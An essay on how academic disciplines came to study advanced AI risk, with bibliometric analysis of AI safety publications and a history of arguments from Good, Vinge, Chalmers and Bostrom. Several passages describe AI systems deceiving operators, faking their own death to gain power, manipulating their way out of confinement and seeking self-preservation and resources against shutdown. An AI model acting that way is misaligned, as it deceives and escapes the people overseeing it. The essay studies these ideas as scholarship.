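# How Philosophy, Computer Science, Law and Economics Took Up or Ignored AI Risk

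## What it means for a discipline to take up a question

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than existing ones will cause very large harm, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Scientists have warned of it since the 1950s, and novelists for longer. University scholars began to treat it as a research question much later, at different times in different fields. Philosophy, computer science, law and economics are good fields to compare because each is clearly relevant. Philosophers study goals and values, computer scientists build the machines, lawyers work on liability and control, and economists study growth and incentives.

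Much of the difficulty comes from the words "of their day". A hiring program that marks down women's applications does harm now, to people researchers can find and count. Work on such harms, along with privacy and accountability, makes up most of the field of AI ethics. Advanced AI risk concerns larger harms from systems that nobody has built yet, so the evidence for it is indirect. At its extreme it includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use "AI existential safety" to mean efforts to prevent harms from AI that are morally comparable to extinction or worse, and they expect such harms mainly from more capable and general future systems. Much of that work concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals or values its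 designers or users intend. "AI safety" is a looser term for research on preventing harm from AI systems of any kind. Publication counts often include robustness, security and fairness under it, so a rising count of AI safety papers need not mean more papers on advanced AI risk.

Uptake is the process by which a discipline comes to publish on a topic, fund research on it, teach it and hire people who study it. It leaves evidence that an outsider can check.

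| Stage | What an observer can find | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated papers | A few articles whose authors seldom build on one another | A single editor or committee |
| Special issues and workshops | A themed journal number, or a small meeting beside a large conference | An organiser who already cares about the topic |
| Articles in leading venues | Papers in the journals or conferences that the whole discipline follows | Reviewers with no prior stake in the topic |
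| Research posts and courses | Job advertisements that name the topic, seminars, doctoral supervision | A department |
| Routine funding | Grants from the discipline's ordinary funders, year after year | Panels of established scholars |

The stages need not come in this order. A rich donor can pay for research posts before any leading journal has printed an article on the topic, and those posts are then better evidence of the donor's interest than of the department's. Special issues are also weak evidence, because one enthusiastic guest editor can produce one. An article in a leading venue is stronger evidence, because it is harder to publish without the approval of colleagues who have no particular interest in the topic.

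### Boundary-work and the label "science fiction"

Philosophers have long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper's was that a scientific theory can, in principle, be refuted by evidence. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, money and authority depend on it. He used the term boundary-work for their habit of attributing selected characteristics to science to exclude some other activity. The characteristics they select depend on what they want to exclude. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science, described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when contrasting it with engineering.

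Gieryn found three occasions for boundary-work. Members of a profession may want to expand into territory that others claim, to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences, or to keep authority and resources for themselves by defining rivals as amateurs or pseudo-scientists. The third bears most on AI risk. Gieryn's example of it is phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists accused the phrenologist George Combe of serving a religious and political mission, holding a theory too vague to refute, and bypassing experts to appeal to the public. The anatomists prevailed, and Combe did not get the university's chair of Logic. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted their questions for debate, and Combe could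 not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. These refusals closed off a post, a place to teach, a leading forum and a specialist meeting, which are close to the items in the table above.

Physiological psychologists later absorbed some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a colleague, so a discipline can take up an idea and still keep out the people who brought it. Phrenology was false, but Gieryn's concept of boundary-work describes only how scholars exclude a rival and leaves open whether the rival deserved it. He also declined to accuse the excluders of bad faith. A discipline that kept AI risk out by boundary-work may therefore still have had good reasons. Gieryn expected the same rhetoric at the borders between disciplines, and quoted the historian Robert Kohler's description of disciplines as "political institutions that demarcate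 areas of academic territory".

"Science fiction" was an effective label for this purpose partly because it was half true. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the study of existential risk to writers of speculative fiction and scientists alarmed by their own fields. They suggest that Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Among the Machines" contains the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Fiction also features in a timeline of early arguments about AI catastrophe in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by lukeprog (2012), the online name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to the problem. Four of the timeline's thirteen dated entries up to 1993 rest wholly or mainly on a play or a work of fiction. One is Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a self-improving program fakes its own death to gather power in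 secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, later analysed that manoeuvre under the name "treacherous turn".

So critics who called the subject science fiction were pointing to a real connection. The label also let them dismiss the subject without arguing against it, because nobody is expected to refute fiction. An author who protested could offer little except more reasoning about machines that did not exist, which was what the critics had objected to. H. G. Wells complained of the same reaction in 1897, when he said that any reviewer in London would call a tale of human extinction utterly impossible.

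The label also reflected a reasonable worry. Storytellers choose gripping scenarios over likely ones, so readers who first meet a danger in stories may misjudge its probability. Beard and Torres cite Bostrom's term for this, "good-story bias". Bostrom warned that people may dismiss a boring scenario as too far-fetched, so the bias can lead them to underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it.

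### How the four disciplines certify work

Each discipline has its own way of marking research as sound enough to build on and to hire people for, so what a publication proves depends on the discipline.

In computer science, this happens mostly through reviewed conferences. Researchers submit full papers to annual meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML, the largest in machine learning. Volunteer reviewers score the papers, and a committee decides within a few months. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Most machine learning authors post a preprint first, and colleagues have often read the important papers before the conference opens.

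Philosophers publish mainly in peer-reviewed journals, and also in books from university presses. An author submits a manuscript to one journal at a time, usually with the author's name removed, and may wait many months for a decision. The best-known general journals reject nearly all submissions. An editor can also reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection and leaves almost no public record.

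Economists circulate working papers, often for years before publication, and a well-known author can shape a debate with one that no journal has accepted. In hiring and promotion, though, departments give great weight to five journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Economists can therefore discuss a question widely in working papers while it remains absent from the journals that matter most for their careers.

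American law differs most from the other disciplines. Law students edit most law reviews and choose the articles, generally without the anonymous expert review that other fields expect. Authors submit to many reviews at once and use an offer from one to press a more prestigious one for a decision. This system can get a new topic into print quickly. But an article in a leading law review is evidence of what able students found interesting, and only indirect evidence of what law professors thought.

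A commenter in the forum thread *Review AI Alignment posts* wrote that academic reviewers seldom dwell on whether a problem is worth solving, because they are mostly checking that the paper addresses one academia has already accepted. If that is right, the first papers on an unfamiliar question, unlike later ones, have to convince reviewers who have never had to think about the question that it is worth studying.

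### Warnings from outside

For about half a century hardly anyone tried. Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind*, but it dealt with whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous. Turing conceded in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he defended conjecture as a guide to useful research. He raised the danger in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, where he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

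Most later writers built on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design another. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Neither the author nor the venue was marginal. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Good published the argument in 1965 in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, while he held research positions at Trinity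 College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

In 1970 Good wrote that the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine might be small, but the consequences would be so large that people should start an association to consider them. He hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also explained that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Lukeprog's timeline includes these passages and takes three of its thirteen entries from Good.

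The next landmark came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first printed treatment of what he called the Singularity, the point at which machines of greater than human intelligence make the future unpredictable. Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), in which he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and named human extinction as one possible result. He argued that locking such a machine up would not work. If you were confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He argued that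 building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge also wrote that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. That is fair to the 1965 passage he quoted, but Good had already named the "extermination of the human race" as a possible outcome in 1959, and his 1970 paper is largely about loss of control. Such an oversight is easy to make when no journal, course or survey article collects earlier work. These were isolated papers in the sense used in the table, and several appeared outside any discipline's regular journals.

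Respectable opinion was open to some discussion of catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote *Our Final Century* (2003) about the dangers of new technology, but he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Burden et al., who are sympathetic to work on AI risk, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable because the claims had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. The religious comparison persisted. In Transformer, a publication funded mainly by a large donor to AI safety, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra likened academics' suspicion of the alignment community to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

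Before Rees wrote, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held no university post, had founded a small organisation called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was founded in July 2000 and first aimed to hasten the creation of machines smarter than humans. The organisation, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says it turned towards making such machines safe between 2000 and 2003. It describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superhuman AI as a technical problem.

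The institute's people published where their writing could appear immediately. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that early texts went out to mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. These lists included Extropians, which began in 1991, and SL4, which opened a few months before the institute did. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions private, so outsiders could not cite them. In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing the blog posts that led to LessWrong, a public forum. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for specialists, came later.

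Some researchers are satisfied with the detailed criticism a forum post can draw within hours. In the discussion under *Publish or perish*, one researcher reported working full-time on alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and had no immediate plans to publish one. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked others outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The Alignment Forum also selects its members, but its approval carries little weight with a university hiring committee. It admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators do not consider professional work on alignment sufficient.

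Some alignment researchers now want academic recognition for their field. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), written by the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal, says that forums and preprint servers are fast, but generally at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". The editors plan to pay reviewers and publish a reviewer's summary with each accepted paper. When a reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy, a team member answered that a new journal in a field with contested boundaries had to be careful, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning".

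## What publication and citation counts show

Bibliometrics studies research fields by counting publications, citations and co-authorships. Several groups have used it to measure work on AI safety, with very different totals. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) counted 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023 alone. The totals differ mainly because Azmi and colleagues searched for two phrases, while the Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trained a computer program to recognise the subject, which it defined very broadly.

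### Searching for words

Juric, Sandic and Brcic, at the University of Zagreb, published an early count of papers in the field, *AI safety* (2020). They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, using thirteen queries for topics such as explainability, fairness and value alignment. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, a measure known as precision. They give no estimate of recall, the share of all on-topic papers that a search finds, which is harder to measure because someone has to find the missing papers by other means.

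They found that research increased significantly from 2015, with work on making AI decisions explainable contributing the most. AI policy had no significant body of papers before 2018. Few papers dealt with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, or interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop a system, though both are among the topics closest to loss of control. Much of the total was ordinary applied machine learning: 1,017 papers had decision trees as a keyword and 929 had fuzzy systems. The technical journal with the most articles, *Expert Systems with Applications*, had 249, while the two leading ethics journals had 32 each.

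Juric and colleagues do not report existential risk separately. Their search for AI ethics papers matched those that combined "existential risk" with "AI", or "superintelligence" with "risk", but it also matched "machine ethics" and "good AI". The growth they report for AI ethics since 2003 therefore combines work on existential risk with other work on AI ethics.

Azmi and colleagues used a much simpler search. They looked in Scopus, a large commercial index, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the 608 documents they found, only 14 date from before 2017 and about 82% date from 2021 or later. There were 86 in 2023, 198 in 2024 and 120 in the first half of 2025. Some of that rise comes from wider use of the term. Good's 1965 article and Vinge's 1993 talk are missing because neither man called the subject AI safety. The oldest document is a 1995 article by M. G.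 Rodd in an engineering journal, which the search found because its title is "Safe AI—is this possible?"

The same search also returned some unrelated documents. The 20 most cited include a review of methods for monitoring aircraft batteries and a paper on a framework whose acronym is SAFE-AI. The set is so small that one prolific author can also change the rankings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has 25 documents in it, and Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution, with 25.

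### Following citations

A keyword search misses relevant papers that use other terms. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, reduced this problem by starting from citations. They used a map of science from CSET, where both worked, that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They chose three technical areas: robustness (whether a system keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a system infer its objective from people). They listed 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

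The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million in all the clusters that were mostly about AI. The largest of the eight, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to make a system fail.

Toner and Acharya acknowledged that this took a lot of judgement. They thought reward learning was an awkward fit because much of the research in those clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. For one of those clusters, the brief estimates the relevant share at 81% in the main text but 56% in an appendix. The method also counts irrelevant papers inside a chosen cluster, which raises the overall estimate, and omits relevant papers outside it, which lowers the estimate. Nobody knows which error is larger, so 0.8% is only a rough order of magnitude.

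### A share that stayed at 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three editions of its figures. The first is *The state of global AI safety research*, and the second is *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third is a set of online tables, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes their release. The tables list countries and give no world total. By the Observatory's count, though, American authors appear on 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 in all. The same calculation from its tables for AI research as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles.

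| Years | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research | Citations per article: safety, all AI | Safety articles with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 33, 16 | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 312% | 2% | 28, 16 | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | no world figure | about 3% (calculated) | no world figure | 21% |

The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in each of the first two periods, yet the share stayed at 2%. One reason is that AI research as a whole also grew quickly, by 121% between 2017 and 2022, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*. That overall growth is enough to explain a good part of the rise in safety articles.

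The rest of the rise does show researchers turning towards safety, though the flat 2% hides it. Safety output in 2022 was 4.15 times that of 2017, while AI output was 2.21 times, so safety's share in a single year nearly doubled. The 2% is an average over six years. If both literatures grew at steady rates, it corresponds to about 1.3% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2022. The second edition could hardly have given a very different average from the first, because they share five of their six years. Even in 2022, some 97% of AI papers were about something other than safety.

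In the newest tables, AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in the United States, China and India. From 2019 to 2024, safety articles with American authors grew by 66%, while American AI research grew by 35%. Safety articles grew by 365% in China and 1,481% in India, while AI research grew by 119% and 212%. Safety made up about 4.5% of American AI articles over the period and 1.5% of Chinese ones.

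It is less clear whether the share really rose from 2% to 3%. The first edition's rounded totals, 30,000 out of 1.2 million, come to 2.5%, so rounding may explain part of the increase. The underlying data also changed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping Web of Science as a source removed roughly 7% of publications, and that correcting authors' affiliations lowered some counts. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over editions that largely overlap, so changes in the records probably explain much of that fall.

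Safety articles receive well above the AI average in citations, but a small share of them receives most of those citations, so the average is an uncertain sign of the field's standing. In the newest tables, 1,643 American safety articles rank among the most cited tenth of safety articles worldwide. They average 235 citations, against 48 for all American safety articles, which means that 14% of the American articles received about two-thirds of the citations. Some of the most cited papers have little to do with advanced AI. Toner and Acharya counted more than 6,000 citations to one 2015 paper on adversarial examples. The documents that Azmi and colleagues found by searching for phrases averaged only 6.5.

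### How errors grow when a topic is rare

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its database describes how the Observatory's program learned from human judgements. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two groups shared a written definition but agreed only 75% of the time, so no program could be very accurate. The Observatory's program had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on its test articles.

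If those rates held for the whole database, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would be relevant, and the program would have missed about 8,000 other relevant ones. The true total would then be about 41,000, close to the published figure, even though more than a quarter of the articles counted would be irrelevant.

The rates may not hold, because precision depends on how common the topic is. For example, suppose a database has 1,000,000 papers, 2% of which are relevant, and a classifier finds 90% of the relevant papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

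| Invented example | Papers in the database | Papers the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Irrelevant | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,800 |

The classifier wrongly includes only 1% of irrelevant papers, but there are so many of them that about 35% of the papers it returns are irrelevant. Its count of relevant papers is also 39% too high.

If the same classifier had the same error rates on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the database, it would find 900 of the 1,000 relevant papers and add 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of its results would be wrong. The errors also distort measured growth. If the relevant papers in the first example doubled to 40,000 while the database stayed the same size, the classifier would flag 45,600 papers, a rise of 64% instead of 100%.

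Safety papers were much more common among the Observatory's test articles than in AI research generally, since staff took some candidates from safety-related conferences and workshops. The published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were relevant, compared with about 2% of AI research overall. If irrelevant papers were wrongly included at the same rate in the full database as in the test, precision there would be far below 73.1%. That rate is probably lower in the full database, because most AI papers, such as those on crop yields or traffic cameras, are much easier to rule out than a borderline paper from a safety workshop. Precision among the 45,000 could therefore be higher or lower than the test score.

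### Why these are not counts of work on existential risk

The Emerging Technology Observatory's count would not show how many scholars study human extinction even if its classifier were perfect, because it includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers bias, explainability, noisy data and the training of users, so studies of biased hiring programs and of cameras that fail in fog both count. When the first edition came out, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the breadth was deliberate.

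The definition is also too narrow for this purpose, and it mostly excludes work in philosophy, law and economics. It leaves out research agendas and, normally, theoretical and normative arguments about ethics. Articles that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. So is most work on public policy, because it tries to shape developers' incentives and does not deal directly with how to build safer systems. An article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count. A philosopher's argument about what a superintelligent machine would want, a lawyer's proposal for strict liability and an economist's model of growth under a risk of extinction could therefore all go uncounted, and the total of 45,000 articles mostly measures technical research.

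Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The second phrase commonly means a risk of killing a significant fraction of humanity or greatly reducing well-being worldwide. They found 3,437 documents, grouped them by shared references, and discarded groups on unrelated topics, such as the existential risk an illness poses to a patient. The remaining set grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

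AI was only one of ten groups, which also included pandemics, climate change and food security. Even if all 150 documents had been about AI, they would have equalled about 2% of the 7,500 safety articles that the Observatory counted in an average year. The comparison is rough because Jehn and colleagues' search includes documents that mention existential risk only in passing and misses papers on loss of control that use neither of its search phrases.

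Toner and Acharya found a ninth cluster that gives a similar impression. It contained 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence. They judged 41% of these relevant, give or take ten percentage points, or about 500 papers, compared with 15,197 in the eight technical clusters. The ninth cluster's most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. The second was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in which AI researchers recast philosophical worries as technical tasks, and the third was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

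Narrower definitions help only up to a point. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey of three machine learning conferences, leaves out fairness and general reliability and still finds that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The researchers wanted to score each paper for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

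### What the databases miss

Databases add publications with a delay. The Observatory warns that its two most recent years may be materially incomplete, and each edition's data end in a fairly recent year, so its growth rates may be too low. Shares are less affected, because records arrive late for all of AI research. Citations take longer still, since other scholars have to read a paper, write their own and get it published. More than half of Azmi and colleagues' documents date from 2024 or 2025 and had hardly begun to collect citations when they ran their search. The wait is longer in philosophy, where journals are slow, than in machine learning, where researchers post preprints, so a comparison of recent citations across disciplines would favour computer science for that reason alone.

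The Observatory also counts only articles with English titles or abstracts, and it has lost access to some Chinese sources it once used. The loss may be small for technical topics. Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords, in a database that then included a large Chinese collection, and found no further clusters. The loss may be larger in law, because a scholar who writes about German or Chinese liability rules for judges and colleagues at home has little reason to write in English.

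Publication counts omit forum posts, although much early work on alignment appeared only there. Juric and colleagues remarked that a considerable amount of interesting research was in blogs and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. The omission affects trends as well as totals, because when someone who used to post on LessWrong starts submitting to conferences, the count rises without any increase in research. This is partly an advantage for a study of uptake, since the move into reviewed venues is part of what it measures, but a steep rise in publications can exaggerate how much thinking about the problem has grown.

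General indexes also cover law reviews and books poorly. Many student-edited law reviews do not register the digital identifiers that indexes use to match records, and many of their articles are indexed without an abstract. About half of the records in the Observatory's database have no abstract. Its classifier uses titles and abstracts, so it could easily miss a law article that has no abstract and a title that only hints at its subject. Coverage of books is worse, with only 6 whole books among Azmi and colleagues' 608 documents. Their list of the 20 most cited documents, headed by an article with 104 citations, does not include *Superintelligence*.

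### Comparing the four disciplines

No published count appears to compare philosophy, computer science, law and economics using a single definition of advanced AI risk. Azmi and colleagues' breakdown by subject is the closest substitute.

| Scopus subject | Documents | Share of the 608 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 455 | 75% |
| Arts and humanities | 77 | 13% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 13% |
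| Economics, econometrics and finance | 10 | 2% |

The percentages in their paper are lower (40% for computer science, for example) because they are shares of all subject labels, and one document can have several. The labels are based on the journal or conference, not the author's department. Philosophy is not separated from the rest of arts and humanities, and law has no row of its own. The search phrase also favours computer science, since economists are more likely to write "transformative AI", and lawyers "catastrophic harm", than "AI safety".

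Raw counts are also not adjusted for the size of each discipline. Of the documents, 12 came from *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, and 17 came from NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, many times more than the journal publishes, so the topic took up a far larger share of the journal. However, most of the 12 could have come from a single special issue.

OpenAlex would be a practical starting point for a proper comparison. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for a free companion dataset explains how the dataset labels works in OpenAlex as AI safety or not. Those labels come from the same classifier and have the same exclusions, so a researcher could use them to check the computer science results but would need a new definition for the other fields. The simplest definition would cover any work whose main subject is advanced AI risk.

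The search for candidates should then be wide. It could combine Jehn and colleagues' query with each discipline's own terms, and add every work that cites *Superintelligence* to catch papers with unfamiliar vocabulary. But a paper that cites the book may not be relevant. Toner and Acharya suspected that many papers citing Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, another much-cited book about the future of AI, did so only for its remark that perception is harder for computers than abstract thought. The researcher would also have to fill gaps from specialist indexes: PhilPapers for philosophy, RePEc for economics and its working papers, and HeinOnline for law reviews.

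Next, people from each field would read a sample of the candidates, without seeing the author or venue, and decide which ones met the definition. They would also need to read a sample of rejected papers, because a search is likely to miss more in some disciplines than in others. If the topic is rare, they would have to read many rejected papers to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search rejects 50,000 law articles and that readers find 2 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000. The best estimate is that the search missed 100 articles, but because that estimate is based on only 2 cases, the true number could plausibly be 20 or 300.

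Finally, the researcher would divide each discipline's total by the number of works it published in the same years, and would report its leading venues separately. Classifying each paper by both its venue and its author's department would show whether economists published on the subject in economics journals or had to publish elsewhere.

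## Philosophy and AI risk

Nick Bostrom put much of the philosophical case for worrying about advanced AI into a short 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It appeared in a conference volume on systems research and cybernetics, which few philosophers read. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, might not have humanlike motives. He imagined one whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People would have to choose such a machine's starting goals with great care, since it would have no reason of its own to give them up.

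In the same year, the *Philosophical Quarterly*, a respected general journal, published Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Philosophy journals were evidently willing to print strange conclusions. But a referee could check the simulation argument step by step, as an exercise in probability, while the AI argument depended partly on what engineers would one day build. There is no evidence that a general journal refused the AI paper, and Bostrom may not have submitted it to one.

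In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its first funding came through a new interdisciplinary school endowed by the technology author James Martin. Research on extinction thus had a place in a leading philosophy department before the discipline's journals had shown much interest in it. AI was only one of the institute's early subjects, alongside human enhancement, pandemics and how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

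### Chalmers and the singularity

David Chalmers was already among the best-known living philosophers, for his work on consciousness, when he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in 2010. He had given an early version at the Singularity Summit, a meeting organised by Yudkowsky's institute. The paper restated Good's intelligence explosion as an argument with numbered premises:

1. There will be AI of human level.
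2. If there is AI of human level, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers gave each premise a time frame (centuries for the first, decades for the others) and added the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. He defended the second premise by appealing to what he called extendible methods, which can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Parents can make a human-level intelligence, but they cannot improve the process to make a much greater one. Engineers can usually improve their processes, so if they reach human level by programming or machine learning, they can probably go further.

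The third premise depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the one before. If every generation is 10% better than its predecessor, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers discussed diminishing returns of this kind and thought them unlikely to stop the process early. Much of the later disagreement is about whether he was right.

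He also remarked that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had neglected the subject, though one might expect them to find it fascinating. Most of the discussion, he wrote, had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off.

Chalmers's own paper appeared in the interdisciplinary *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which then invited responses, 26 by his count. The economist Robin Hanson compared conflict between people and intelligent machines to older conflicts between generations. Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined the claim that engineers must be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They pointed out that only a planet where evolution succeeded has anyone on it to ask the question, so human existence is weaker evidence than it looks.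 Chalmers had made the topic respectable enough to argue about, but many of the other respondents preferred to discuss the second half of his paper, on whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Philosophers of mind were already studying such questions about minds and personal identity.

### Two theses in search of a journal

Bostrom set out the standard account of the danger in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, a specialist journal for the philosophy of AI. The paper defends two theses.

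The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for a very wide range of goals, so intelligent agents with different goals would probably pursue the same means. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described similar "drives" in 2008.

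Together, the two theses imply that a machine can be dangerous even if it is merely indifferent to people. The paperclip machine doesn't have the goal of harming people, but they can switch it off, and they are using resources that it could use. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also argued that the first such machine might improve too quickly for anyone to oppose it, and explained at length why the obvious methods of control might fail. The book, published by Oxford University Press, became a bestseller, so many people outside philosophy encountered the two theses before most philosophy journals had published anything on them.

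One reason for the delay is that the orthogonality thesis applied an old philosophical claim to a new subject. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone sets no goals, and philosophers had debated the point ever since. A referee who agreed with Hume might ask what the paper added. A follower of Kant, who thinks that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties, might reject the thesis, but would want to discuss reason and duty rather than machines. Judging how the claim applied to machines required views about computing, in which referees in ethics had no special competence. Philosophers who specialised in AI had mostly been asking instead whether a computer could think, understand or be conscious.

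The people who knew the arguments best also had little need to publish in journals. Bostrom had an institute and a publisher, and Yudkowsky's readers were online. Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", one of the most careful statements of the case, first circulated in 2021 as a report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. General journals therefore published few articles on the subject partly because they received few submissions. Nobody can say how much this contributed, because desk rejections are not recorded.

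### Philosophers who think the argument fails

Some philosophers considered the case for AI risk and rejected it. John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in 2014 and argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, only those that people read into them, so a malicious superintelligence is not a real danger. The usual reply is that the argument does not depend on malice or any kind of inner life. A chess program beats its opponent without wanting anything in Searle's sense, and a machine that reliably chose actions leading to more paperclips would be just as dangerous if it didn't really want them.

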